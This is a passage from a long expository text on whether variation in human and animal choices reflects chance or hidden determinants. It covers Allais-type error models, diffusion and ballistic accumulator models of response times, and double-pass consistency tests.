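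When slip rates differ between people and questions, overall shares can mislead a researcher who looks at nothing else. Suppose half the people in an experiment prefer the safe option on both of two questions and half prefer the risky one on both. On the first question, those who prefer safety never slip and the others slip 40% of the time, so the safe option gets 70% of the choices. On the second question the rates are swapped, and the safe option gets 30%. The majority reverses even though everyone has the same preference on both questions. Birnbaum says that thousands of articles, including some of his own, drew conclusions from comparisons that ignored such errors.

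His remedy is to ask everyone each question twice. One experiment used a variant of a famous problem called the Allais paradox:

| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 20% chance of $48, otherwise $4 | 10% chance of $96, otherwise $4 |
| Question 2 | 80% chance of $96, otherwise $48 | 90% chance of $96, otherwise $4 |

Expected utility theory holds that people weigh the utility of each outcome by its probability. On both questions, the safe option then beats the risky one by

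0.2u($48) − 0.1u($96) − 0.1u($4),

so a person who prefers the safe option on one question must prefer it on the other. But among the 107 participants, the risky option received 66% of the answers to question 1 and only 17% of the answers to question 2. Redrawn preferences cannot explain this if every possible draw obeys expected utility theory, because each draw would favour the same side on both questions and the two shares would be equal.

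Slips could make the shares differ, but they cannot easily explain the repetitions. Forty-three people chose the risky option on question 1 and the safe one on question 2, then did the same again. Someone who obeyed expected utility theory would have to make the same slip twice to produce this pattern. With slip rates of about 10% to 13%, which fit the number of changed answers, that would happen less than 2% of the time. Birnbaum reports that every model with only expected-utility preferences fits badly, even with four separate error rates, while models that allow other preferences fit well. Lee (2018), in *Bayesian methods for analyzing true-and-error models*, reached the same conclusion using a different statistical method. He found almost no evidence on whether slips are equally common everywhere.

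The repetitions also help to explain the 66%. On question 1, 24 people changed their answer. If slips are equally likely in both directions, the rate e satisfies

2e(1 − e) = 24/107,

which gives about 13%. About 72% of the group then really prefer the risky option, and slips pull its share down to 66%. Had everyone chosen it independently with probability 0.66, about 48 people would have changed their answer. So a stable share in a group can come mostly from lasting differences between people. What the model counts as a slip, though, is any departure from the person's usual preference, and some hidden cause might determine every one of them.

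### Varying an answer on purpose

A person may also vary her answers because she would rather have a mixture than either option alone. One simple way to represent this is to say that picking A with probability p is worth

pa + (1 − p)b + cp(1 − p)

to her, where a and b are the values of the two options and c is how much she values hedging between them. The best p is ½ + (a − b)/2c, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. If A's advantage is 0.4c, she should pick A 70% of the time. If it is c or more, she should always pick A. She would therefore vary her answers only when the options are fairly close, but noise has much the same effect, so the experimenter needs another test.

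In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015, final version 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva asked people the same questions several times, sometimes far apart and sometimes in a row. They told people in advance when questions would be repeated in a row. According to *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018), they asked each of these questions three times.

Agranov and Ortoleva report in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022) that even then, 71% of participants gave different answers to the same question. Participants who varied their answers more when the repetitions were in a row also tended to vary them more when the repetitions were far apart. Almost all the variation came in hard questions, where neither option was clearly better.

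Forgetting cannot explain why people changed an answer they had just given, and simple slips should have appeared in the easy questions too. A preference that wavers from moment to moment is harder to rule out. In *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), Agranov and Ortoleva tested more directly whether people want to randomise by offering them a random mixture of the options. Most people chose to randomise in most of the questions, which is good evidence that many people like to do so.

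But a wish to mix doesn't require a random mechanism. Someone who faces a question three times can plan to answer A, A, B. If the experimenter then picks one of the three answers at random and gives her what she chose, she receives A with probability 2/3, and all the chance comes from the experimenter's pick. Her answers would look inconsistent even though she had planned them.

### Lapses that come in stretches

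Animals that judge sights or sounds for a reward usually get some trials wrong even when the right answer is obvious. Researchers call these errors lapses and have traditionally blamed them on inattention or clumsy movements, like human slips. Ashwood and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, argued that many apparent lapses in mice happen because the animal has switched strategy. A mouse may follow the stimulus for a long stretch, then largely ignore it and favour one side.

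A made-up example shows how the two accounts can imply the same error rate. Suppose a mouse must go left or right, each side is correct half the time, and the mouse gets 10% of the easiest trials wrong. It might lapse at random on 10% of trials. Or it might follow the stimulus perfectly for 80% of the session and go right regardless of the stimulus for the other 20%, which makes it wrong on half of the trials in that 20%. If it lapses at random, the chance that an error is followed by another error is 10%. If it switches strategies and its stretches of going right last about 50 trials, that chance is about 49%, and every error is a turn to the right.

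Ashwood and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, in which an animal moves between states that the experimenter can't observe directly. As *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* explains, each state has its own decision rule. *Psychedelics shift decision strategies and reconfigure orbitofrontal dynamics* uses a typical rule, in which the probability P of going right satisfies

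log(P/(1 − P)) = bias + w₁ × evidence + w₂ × previous choice + w₃ × win-stay/lose-switch.

The bias and the weights differ from state to state. In an attentive state, w₁ is large and the rest are near zero. In a state where the animal just goes right, the bias is large and w₁ is near zero. A second set of probabilities governs how the animal moves between states.

This method still involves chance, because the animal chooses with some probability within each state and changes state with some probability. But a change of state may have a measurable cause. In *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, researchers let mice run on a wheel and left long gaps between trials, so that the animals ranged from drowsy to highly aroused. Their arousal and spontaneous movements helped predict how they made decisions. An error that looks random given only the stimulus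 may be much less random once the mouse's state is also known.

In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) offered a different explanation for lapses in rats. They proposed that a rat sometimes tries the less promising action because it is still uncertain how much reward that action will bring. When they changed the size or probability of the reward for one action, only the lapses involving that action changed. If general inattention caused the lapses, the effect should not have been limited to one action. Both explanations could be right, since an animal might explore more in some states than in others.

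### Would a rational mind use chance?

If an observer can't tell from behaviour whether a mechanism is random or deterministic, they have to rely on how plausible each possibility was to begin with. That depends partly on whether randomness would be useful, since evolution and learning tend to favour useful traits.

A well-known argument from Bayesian decision theory implies that it would not. The theory says that an agent should assign probabilities to the possible states of the world and choose the action with the highest expected utility. If she picks A with probability r and B otherwise, her expected utility is

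r × EU(A) + (1 − r) × EU(B).

The expected payoff of choosing between A and B with a coin is an average of their expected payoffs, so it can't exceed that of always choosing the better option. The coin does no harm when A and B are exactly equal, but otherwise it lowers the expected payoff, as probability matching does.

The argument assumes that the world doesn't respond to how she chooses. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors learns her strategy before he moves, she should randomise. If he doesn't, and she thinks he is even slightly more likely to play rock, she should play paper.

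In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) accepts the argument but finds two reasons for using chance that it doesn't rule out. The first, a modest one, is that a person who has no time to work out sensible probabilities should take whichever option looks best at that point, and sometimes that option involves chance. A footballer taking a penalty may have no better plan than to pick a side at random, though with more time to think he might find a better fixed choice.

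Icard's second reason applies even to an agent who can think for as long as she likes. If her memory is limited, choosing at random can let her do things that no fixed rule she could follow would let her do. The best-known example is the absent-minded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein discussed in 1997. A driver is heading home on a road with two exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

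He would like to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, but he can't follow this plan because he can't tell the exits apart. If his rule is fixed, he must do the same at both. Always leaving earns 0, and always continuing earns 1. Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at each exit, with a separate draw each time. He leaves at the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so he expects

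4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The driver's expected payoff is greatest when he drives on at each exit with probability p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He then leaves at the first exit a third of the time, takes the valuable second exit 2/9 of the time, and drives past both 4/9 of the time.

The Bayesian argument still holds for a single toss made before he sets off. If he used it to choose between "always leave" and "always continue", he would earn somewhere between 0 and 1 on average. He gains from tossing separately at each exit because this lets him do different things at two exits he can't tell apart.

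When he is at an exit, leaving and continuing have the same expected value, so the benefit of choosing by chance appears only when one compares whole policies. He meets the first exit on every journey and the second on two thirds of them, so any exit he meets is the first with probability 3/5. Leaving is worth 4 at the second exit and nothing at the first, which averages 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average at the first exit and 1 at the second, which averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

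Memory matters in less contrived cases too. Icard considers an agent who watches tosses of a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time and must keep guessing which. The two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, and she can be in only two mental states, one for each guess. The best fixed rule is to start with 99% and switch permanently to 90% at the first tail. But even the 99% coin will eventually land tails, so this rule is right 68% of the time after 100 tosses, 57% after 200, and hardly more than half after 500.

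If she now returns to her first guess with a probability of about 3% whenever she sees a head, she is right about 77% of the time in the long run, whichever coin it is. The random step lets her recover from a misleading tail without counting heads. An agent who could count would not need the random step, but she would need more states.

The gain from randomizing can also be small. In another of Icard's examples, a driver will meet 35 stop signs on empty roads. At each sign there is a 10% chance that a police officer is watching, and the fine for not stopping is 20 units. Stopping K times costs 1.1ᴷ units, because the wear on the car builds up. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three signs, at an expected cost of about 27.1 units. The driver can't follow this plan if he has no memory of what he did before. If he skips each sign with probability 0.1, his expected cost is 27.4 units,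 compared with 28.1 if he always stops.

Experiments with pigeons fit the idea that animals turn to chance when a rule becomes too hard to remember. In 1993, Armando Machado rewarded pigeons for producing all short sequences of left and right pecks equally often. When only single pecks counted, the ideal strategy was to alternate left and right, and the pigeons learned to do it. When pairs counted, they learned to repeat left, left, right, right, though with more difficulty. For sequences of three, the best rule is to repeat an eight-peck cycle, LLLRLRRR. None of the pigeons learned this, and nearly all ended up producing pecks that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tosses.

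In all three tasks, a pigeon that did well pecked left about half the time. An observer who knew only this frequency would have missed the change from a simple cycle to random-looking pecking. As with Neuringer's students, though, passing the tests doesn't show where the variation came from.

All this should somewhat raise the probability that a mind uses a random mechanism in tasks that demand more memory than the mind has. But it gives no support to the idea that people choose randomly in the light-prediction game, where always choosing green earns the most and requires almost no memory. If matchers do choose randomly there, they earn less than they could, perhaps because they carry over a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

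The argument also doesn't show where the variation would come from. The absent-minded driver could look at his clock and leave if the seconds were divisible by three, which would work as well as dice if the readings at the two exits were unrelated. He could not so easily rely on a pseudorandom generator in his head. Its stored number would have to change between the exits, and a number that changes as he drives is a kind of memory, which he is supposed to lack. A source that fluctuates by itself, such as noise in nerve cells, therefore suits limited memory better, but Icard leaves open whether an animal can use that noise when chance would be useful.

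## Cognitive models that predict the same response times

Most of the records discussed so far list what a person or animal chose. Psychologists usually also measure how long each choice took, because models that predict the same choices may predict different times. A person who repeatedly judges similar pictures may answer after 400 milliseconds on one trial and 625 on the next, and a model of her decisions should account for this spread as well as her errors.

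Many current models predict response times by assuming that evidence for an answer accumulates until it reaches a threshold. When it crosses the threshold determines both the response and its time. The models also add some "non-decision time" for seeing the picture and pressing the button. The two most popular models of this kind differ in where they introduce randomness.

### Noise during a decision or between decisions

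In the diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, a single quantity X starts between two thresholds, one for each answer. As *Sequential sampling models with variable boundaries and non-normal noise* explains, it moves at a constant average rate with random noise added, and the threshold it hits first decides the response. Over a very short time dt, it changes by

dX = v dt + s dW.

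Here v is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence accumulates. The term dW is a random step drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance dt, and s sets the size of the noise.

Suppose that v is 2 per second, s is 1, and X starts at 0. In one millisecond the drift adds 0.002, but the noise typically moves X by about 0.032, sixteen times as much. Over a second the drift adds 2, but the noise typically moves X by only 1, because noise grows with the square root of time, as it did with the square root of the number of pooled units. With thresholds at 0.5 and −0.5, the person is right 88% of the time and takes 0.19 seconds on average, excluding non-decision time. With thresholds at 1 and −1, she is right 98% of the time but takes 0.48 seconds. The model therefore explains why people make more mistakes when they hurry.

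Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, proposed the linear ballistic accumulator, which has no noise during the decision. Each answer has its own accumulator, which grows in a straight line:

x(t) = z + kt.

The starting point z and the growth rate k vary by chance from trial to trial, but stay fixed within a trial. Suppose the threshold is 100. If the accumulator for "left" starts at 20 and grows by 200 a second, it reaches the threshold after 0.4 seconds. If the accumulator for "right" starts at 50 and grows by 100 a second, it would need 0.5 seconds, so the person answers "left". On another trial, the accumulator for "right" might grow by 150 a second and reach the threshold first.

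This mechanism is deterministic if the starting points and rates count as part of the person's inner state, and random if the description includes only the picture she sees. Hurrying also causes errors here, but it does so because a lower threshold gives the faster accumulator less time to overcome a bad start. Suppose the correct accumulator starts at 0 and grows by 200 a second, while the wrong one starts at 50 and grows by 150. The wrong one reaches a threshold of 100 first, but if the threshold is 300, the correct one has time to overtake it.

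The diffusion model usually includes random variation between trials too. In its simplest form, with X starting midway between the thresholds, it predicts that wrong answers take as long as right ones. But in difficult tasks people's errors are often slower, so Ratcliff let the drift rate vary from trial to trial. If v is 3 on half the trials and 1 on the other half, with thresholds at 0.5 and −0.5, right answers take 0.19 seconds on average and wrong ones 0.22. Most of the errors come from the trials with the lower rate, which are slower.

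### Any set of times from steady growth

Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, asked how much these models explain through their structure and how much through assumptions about what varies between trials. In a small example of their core argument, a person takes 400, 500 and 625 milliseconds on three trials. If evidence starts at 0 and grows steadily to a threshold of 100, growth rates of 250, 200 and 160 per second reproduce these times exactly.

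The same recipe works for any set of times. Dividing 100 by each observed time gives a set of growth rates, and each simulated trial draws its rate from that set. The simulated times then have the observed distribution, whatever its shape, even if the real times came from a diffusion process. This works because the recipe turns all the effects of momentary noise into differences in growth rate. It can also reproduce errors. If the person sometimes gives a wrong answer after 500 milliseconds, the accumulator for that answer sometimes gets a rate of 200, and the other one gets a rate of 0.

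Jones and Dzhafarov proved that the ballistic and diffusion models can each match any pattern of responses and response times if nothing restricts how their quantities vary between trials. For the diffusion model, the proof also requires that the noise during a trial can be arbitrarily small.

Chance could also set the threshold. If evidence always grows by 200 a second, thresholds of 80, 100 and 125 give the same three times. Jones and Dzhafarov showed how to translate the diffusion and ballistic models into this form, even with the models' usual restrictions in place. So response times alone don't show whether chance acts during a decision or only sets a growth rate or threshold beforehand. Yes-or-no answers have a similar limit, as the hidden list in an earlier section showed.

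A model that can match any data predicts nothing by itself, but adding an assumption about a second experiment can make it testable. Suppose the experimenter now asks the person to be careful, and her threshold doubles to 200. If her growth rates stay the same, her times must double to 800, 1,000 and 1,250 milliseconds. If they are 700, 800 and 900, either the model is wrong or being careful also changed her growth rates. The test therefore depends on assuming that being careful leaves those rates unchanged. Jones and Dzhafarov found no other assumption of this kind that restricts the models, and they considered this one theoretically questionable.

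### Whether the restrictions are justified

Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown (2014) replied in defence of the models in *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models*. They agreed that a model with arbitrarily flexible distributions would be unfalsifiable, and said that this is why nobody had proposed one in over fifty years. They rejected the conclusion that existing models succeed because of their distributions.

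Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon (2014) objected in *The Diffusion Model Is Not a Deterministic Growth Model* that Jones and Dzhafarov had stretched the word "diffusion" to cover models with almost no diffusion. In the standard model, noise during the trial causes most of the variation in response times, and differences between trials mainly affect the speed of errors relative to correct answers.

These replies show that the models researchers use in practice can fail. But if a restriction makes a model testable, researchers have to justify the restriction, and a good fit to the response times doesn't justify it. Jones and Dzhafarov saw "no clear reason to expect a Gaussian" (a bell curve) for growth rates. Heathcote and colleagues themselves wrote that researchers had originally chosen these distributions for practical reasons.

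In *“Reliable organisms from unreliable components” revisited*, Smith (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that if many noisy nerve cells represent a picture and the brain adds up their signals, the total will roughly follow a bell curve, provided the cells are independent enough. Smith admits that real cells are weakly correlated, which weakens the argument, but still considers the bell curve the most natural assumption until someone has a detailed neural model.

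Smith also objects to the ballistic model as an account of the brain. A defender might explain its steady growth by saying that noise averages out over a large population of cells, but Smith asks why averaging would remove the noise from moment to moment and leave large differences from trial to trial. One possible answer is that all the cells share some disturbances, such as a drop in alertness that lasts several seconds. Averaging would leave these in place, just as it couldn't remove the effect of the glare on the 101 units. Smith allows that the two kinds of variation may have different sources, but says nobody has worked out a theory of why only one of them should average out.

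Even under these restrictions, different models can predict the same response times. For example, evidence that starts at 20 and grows by 200 per second reaches a threshold of 100 in 0.4 seconds, as does evidence that starts at 0 and grows by 250 per second. Jones (2021), in *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, showed that the standard ballistic model is equivalent to one in which the starting point never varies. In this second model, the growth rates have a single-peaked distribution that stays the same when people try to be faster or more careful. In simulations with real data, Jones also found that a diffusion model with variable growth rates could closely mimic one with variable starting points and the same amount of momentary noise.

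Researchers can also look for what causes the growth rate to vary. According to *Pupil-linked phasic arousal predicts a reduction of choice bias*, some of this variation goes with changes in arousal, and would look random to a researcher who hadn't measured arousal. Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026) tested the idea in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability*, using data from 132 people who each completed 20 sessions of a memory task, judging whether they had seen a word before. They added known influences on each trial's drift rate to the diffusion model, such as how common the word was, how long ago the person had studied it, and the person's brain activity, recorded from the scalp.

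If the model's random variation merely stood in for such influences, it should have shrunk when the researchers added them to the model, as it did in their simulations. In the real data, the measured influences explained a good deal of the variation in accuracy and speed, but the estimate of random variation hardly fell. Sun and colleagues suspect that some other process makes errors slow, and that the model counts its effects as random variation in drift. So we can't take the size of a random term in a well-fitting model as a measure of how much chance there is in the mind.

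### Searching one item at a time or all at once

Response times can also leave the order of mental steps undecided. Suppose a person memorises a few digits and then says whether another digit was among them, and each extra digit on her list adds about 40 milliseconds to her response time. If each check takes the same time however many digits there are, checking them all at once would take no longer for a long list than a short one, so the increase suggests that she checks them one at a time. But if each check slows down as the list grows, checking them all at once could produce the same increase.

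Around 1970, the psychologist James Townsend showed that a parallel search can give the same response times as a serial one. Suppose a person searches three digits serially, and the digit she is checking has a 1 in 40 chance of being finished in any given millisecond. The three digits then take 120 milliseconds on average. In the parallel search, she starts on all three together but divides a fixed amount of attention between them, so each has a 1 in 120 chance, and the chance that one of them is finished is 1 in 40. She then divides her attention between the remaining two, which each have a 1 in 80 chance, so the total is 1 in 40 again. The last digit gets all her attention and also has a 1 in 40 chance. The wait for the next digit to be finished therefore always has the same distribution as in the serial search, and so does the total time, for any length of list.

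Longer lists would never break this tie, but a different kind of experiment might. Fific (2014), in *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes*, describes a method in which the experimenter varies one factor for each mental process and tests every combination. Each factor has to speed up or slow down its own process without affecting the others. For instance, a person might have to check two digits on a screen, each of which can be clear or faint. If a clear digit takes 100 milliseconds and a faint one 150, three ways of searching give different totals:

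| Way of searching | Both clear | One faint | Both faint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 200 ms | 250 ms | 300 ms |
| Both at once, waiting for both | 100 ms | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| Both at once, stopping at the first | 100 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms |

In the serial search, making the second digit faint adds 50 milliseconds whether or not the first is faint. In a parallel search that waits for both digits, it adds nothing if the first is already faint. In a parallel search that stops once either digit has been processed, it adds time only if the first is faint. Real durations vary, but the average times can still show these patterns. A drawback of the method is that the number of conditions doubles with each added process, so four processes require 16.

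However, the method cannot distinguish the serial search from the parallel search that shares attention. When the digits compete for a fixed amount of attention, two clear ones take 200 milliseconds in all, one clear and one faint take 250, and two faint ones take 300. These times match the serial search because each factor now affects the processing of both digits. If the second digit is faint, the person finishes it after 250 milliseconds when the first is clear, but after 300 when the first is also faint, because a faint first digit takes up part of her attention for longer. The experiment therefore separates the searches only if there is good reason to think that each factor affects only its own process.

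Fific also warns against averaging over people who use different strategies. If everyone in the table's example searches both digits at once, but half wait until they finish both and half stop when they finish the first, their average times will be 100, 125 and 150 milliseconds for zero, one and two faint digits. The averages rise by 25 milliseconds with each faint digit, as they would in a serial search, although nobody in the group searches serially.

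### Seventeen teams and fourteen data sets

Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, tested how well experts can infer mental processes from response times. Twenty students watched clouds of 120 moving dots and judged whether they were drifting left or right. The experimenters varied how many of the dots moved together, whether the students should be fast or accurate, and whether one direction was twice as common as the other. These changes were meant to affect the ease of the task, the students' caution and their bias, respectively.

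Dutilh and colleagues used the results to make 14 data sets, each comparing two conditions that differed in none, one, two or all three of these respects. Seventeen teams, each using a different procedure, then judged which condition in each data set, if either, was higher in ease, caution, bias and non-decision time. The teams did not know what the experimenters had changed.

On average, the teams got 71% of their 56 answers right, and the best team, which used a simple diffusion model, got 84%. Always answering "no difference" would have been right 52% of the time. Teams using the simple diffusion model averaged 74%, those using the full version 73%, and those using the ballistic model 66%. The two teams that fitted no model and relied on summary statistics also averaged 74%, though they knew from experience how such models behave.

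Teams that used different models tended to make different mistakes. When the experimenters had asked students to be accurate, teams with diffusion models often correctly inferred that caution had increased, but wrongly inferred that non-decision time had increased too. Teams with the ballistic model often wrongly inferred that the task had become easier.

These count as mistakes only if asking people to be accurate changes nothing but their caution. It may also make them take longer to press the button, in which case the teams using simple diffusion models were right 83% of the time and those using ballistic models 56%. Or it may make them try harder and take in the evidence better. On the 11 data sets that Dutilh and colleagues could rescore on that assumption, the two groups were right 78% and 76% of the time. The models' ranking therefore depends on how the instructions affected the students,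 which nobody could observe directly.

The results also don't show whether there is noise during a decision. A ballistic model could be a useful way to measure someone's caution even if her evidence never grew in a straight line.

Smith and Lilburn (2020), in *Vision for the blind*, think the choice of task caused part of the problem. The visual system takes about 100 milliseconds to gather light from a faint dot, but in one study it combined the motion of such dots for about 450 milliseconds. Both models assume that evidence begins to flow abruptly. When Smith and Lilburn reanalysed the data with a diffusion model in which the flow builds up gradually, the fit was better and the estimates made more sense. They attribute the mistake to an assumption about vision that had little to do with how people decide.

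### Saving a theory by changing something else

The physicist Pierre Duhem described this situation in 1906. An experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself, because the hypothesis yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, for example about the instruments. When the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine went further and held that people can keep any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call the combined view the Duhem–Quine thesis.

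In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson applied a similar idea to the question of whether people think in pictures or in descriptions. When people judge whether two drawings show the same object at different angles, their response times grow steadily with the angle between the drawings. This suggests that they rotate a mental picture, perhaps at 60 degrees a second, so that a turn of 120 degrees takes two seconds. But they might instead store the object as a list of coordinates and recalculate them one degree at a time, at 60 steps a second, which would produce the same response times. Anderson argued that a suitable change in the process can always make up for a change in the form of representation, so behaviour can't show which form people use. He thought only decisive physiological evidence could.

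Zenon Pylyshyn replied the following year that such a match is too easy to produce. The list can imitate the picture only because someone has chosen its steps to do so. One could recalculate the coordinates for the whole turn at once, and the theory gives no reason why people don't. In his view, a good theory should explain the times by means of a fixed mental machinery that works the same way in many tasks, without a new adjustment for each result. (He thought that picture theories often failed this test too, since nothing about a picture forces it to turn gradually.)

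Smith's criticism of the ballistic model is similar. He accepts that it can reproduce the trade-off between speed and accuracy, but says its designers added variable starting points for that purpose. In the diffusion model, the trade-off follows from adding up noisy evidence. This is a reason to take the diffusion model more seriously, but it doesn't prove the model true, since evolution may well have produced a mechanism that looks contrived.

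### Which ties new evidence could break

In 1991, the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that even if several theories fit the same evidence, it doesn't follow that nobody can ever know which is true. The observations a theory predicts depend on the assumptions and instruments available at the time. Both change, so two theories that now make the same predictions may later make different ones.

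An experimenter can often distinguish decision-making models that predict the same response times by interrupting a person long before she reaches a threshold and making her answer at once. In the diffusion example with v = 2 and s = 1, she would be right 74% of the time after a tenth of a second and 90% after four tenths. In a ballistic model whose accumulators start level, the faster one is always ahead, so waiting wouldn't make her more accurate. Smith mentions related experiments from early research on detecting faint signals, in which accuracy improved with the square root of the number of times people saw or heard a brief stimulus, as one would expect if they added up independent noisy samples.

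Duhem argued that a hypothesis can be kept after a failed prediction by changing other assumptions. A defender of ballistic growth can do this by letting the starting points vary, or by saying that each presentation brings a new growth rate. But such changes have further consequences. If every presentation brings a new rate, for example, the defender needs to say how long a stimulus has to last before the rate can change again, and an experimenter can test that.

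No new data can distinguish between some models because they differ only in their units, like the same distance given in miles and in kilometres. Doubling the drift rate, the noise and the distance to the thresholds in a diffusion model leaves all its predictions unchanged. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* notes that researchers deal with this by fixing the noise, s, at 0.1 by convention.

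Other rivals do disagree, but about something no observation could settle. The standard example comes from Newton's physics, in which a universe at rest and one drifting through space at a constant speed would look the same from inside. A random mechanism and a fixed rule with a hidden list of outcomes would be a similar pair if no instrument could ever detect the list. But if the list has to be somewhere in the brain, examining the brain might distinguish the two even though behaviour can't.

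Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories with the same predictions may not have equal support, because evidence can support a theory without being one of its predictions. Werndl argues for indirect evidence in this way. Steady growth can match any set of response times, but recordings showing that nerve cells are noisy from moment to moment could still be indirect evidence for the diffusion model. How much they support it depends on whether that noise affects the decision or averages out first.

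## Giving the same person the same problem twice

A model may leave some of the variation in a person's decisions unexplained because it omits an influence. An experimenter can check for this, without guessing what the influence is, by giving the person the same problem again. If something in the problem determined her first answer, she should give the same answer again, but if chance determined it, her second answer may differ. Researchers in psychophysics (the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli) call this repeated-input test the double-pass method.

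### How often the two answers should differ

Suppose a person answers many problems twice each, and picks option A 70% of the time in both rounds. If the problem fixes her choice, she picks A both times on 70% of the problems and B both times on the rest, so her two answers never differ. If she makes every choice by an independent draw with a 70% chance of A, she picks A and then B with probability 0.7 × 0.3, and B and then A with probability 0.3 × 0.7. Her answers then differ on

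2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%

of the problems. She might also do some of each. If half the problems fix her choice and she draws at random on the other half, with A at 70% in both halves, her answers differ on 21% of the problems.

A person who draws her answers at random still gives the same answer both times in 58% of cases, so the experimenter has to compare the observed agreement with that figure. The figure rises quickly as choices become more one-sided. Someone who picks A 95% of the time would give the same answer both times on about 90% of problems, even if every choice were an independent draw.

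More generally, if p is her probability of picking A on a particular problem, the disagreement rate is the average of 2p(1 − p) over all problems. When p averages 0.7, this equals 42% minus twice the variance of p. The rate is therefore 42% if p is the same for every problem, and it falls as p varies more between problems.

We can't tell from a rate of 21% how many problems involve chance. Another person might have a favourite answer to every problem, with A the favourite for 76% of them, and depart from her favourite at random 12% of the time. She would also pick A 70% of the time and disagree with herself on 21% of problems, although chance affects all her answers. Showing each problem three times would not distinguish her from the person who draws at random on half the problems. Showing each problem four times could, because the person who draws at random would split two against two on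 about 13% of all problems, and the person with favourites on about 7%.

### Stimulus noise and internal noise

In many perception experiments, people look for a faint target in a random pattern, such as a slightly brighter bar among bars of random brightness. Sometimes the pattern happens to look more like the target in the wrong place. An error caused by this is called stimulus-driven, and it should recur when the same pattern is shown again. Neri (2018), in *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, used blocks of 50 trials in which the last 25 repeated the first 25 in a different order. On each trial, people chose which of two patterns contained the target. He recorded how often they were right and how often they gave the same answer to both presentations of the same patterns.

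From these two numbers one can estimate two quantities. The model says that on each trial the evidence for the correct answer is

d + x + e.

Here d is the average strength of the evidence. The term x is the effect of that trial's random pattern, which has a standard deviation of 1 and stays the same when the pattern returns. The term e is internal noise, which has standard deviation N and takes a new value every time. The person answers correctly when the total is above zero, so her accuracy is

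Φ(d/√(1 + N²)),

with Φ as defined earlier for the bell curve. Accuracy alone can't separate d from N, since a strong signal with a lot of noise gives the same accuracy as a weaker signal with less. But the two presentations share x and not e, so the more internal noise there is, the less often the answers agree. For someone who is right 76% of the time, the model gives these values:

| Internal noise (N) | Share of the variation that is stimulus-driven | Agreement between the two answers |
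|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 20% | 68% |
| Extremely large | Almost 0 | 64% |

The method becomes imprecise towards the bottom of the table. At N = 5, agreement is less than one percentage point above its lowest possible value, so a few chance matches can change the estimate a lot. In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* (2015), Neri treats estimates above 5 as failures.

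The basic model also assumes that people have no preference for one response. Someone who says "left" 90% of the time, whatever she sees, will give the same answer both times on 82% of repeated trials, and under the model, much of this agreement would look like an effect of the stimulus. Neri reanalysed his data with a model that allowed for such preferences and reached the same conclusions.

The same method works for judgements that involve knowledge. Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012), in *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, used data from 39 people who had judged whether strings of letters were Dutch words. The fiftieth block of 500 strings repeated the first, usually several weeks and more than 20,000 judgements later, so people were unlikely to remember their earlier answers. They gave the same answer about 83% of the time, with 90% agreement for strings that weren't words and 76% for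 words. For the rarest words, agreement fell close to 50%. Many of the "word" answers to rare words seem to have been guesses, although psychologists who study reading had usually assumed that a person who answers "word" has recognised the word.

Diependaele and colleagues conclude that even a perfect model of these people could predict only between 83% and 91% of their answers. The upper figure assumes that everyone departs from a favourite answer equally often on every string. Agreement of 83% between their first and second answers then implies a departure rate of about 9%, so a model that always predicts the favourite is right the other 91% of the time. The lower figure assumes that people are completely consistent on 66% of the strings and toss a fair coin on the other 34%. They give the same answer twice on half of those coin-toss strings, and a model can predict only half of the answers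 to them, so the agreement and the model's accuracy are both 83%.

Response times were less repeatable. By the researchers' own formula, the stimulus-driven share of the variance in response times equals the correlation between the two rounds, which is roughly a quarter. They say that an ideal model would explain only about 8% of the variance, but this figure is the square of the correlation and seems too low.

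### Choosing between two slot machines

In these tasks, variation mostly produces errors. But when people choose between a familiar option and one they know little about, variation can help by leading them to try options they would otherwise ignore. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, asked how much of this variation is random.

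Participants played short games with two slot machines. Each machine gave a number of points that varied around its own average, and participants tried to earn as many points as possible. For the first four plays, the computer told them which machine to use, so the researchers controlled what everyone had seen. The participants then had either one free choice or six. With six, trying the less promising machine first can be worthwhile, because what they learn will help with the other five.

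The researchers repeated games several minutes later with exactly the same four opening plays and payouts, without telling the participants. Eighty students took part. The researchers excluded 15 who were not reliably better than chance at finding the better machine, though including them didn't change the main results. The remaining 65 played an average of 65.3 repeated pairs each. Wang and Wilson analysed only the first free choice in each game.

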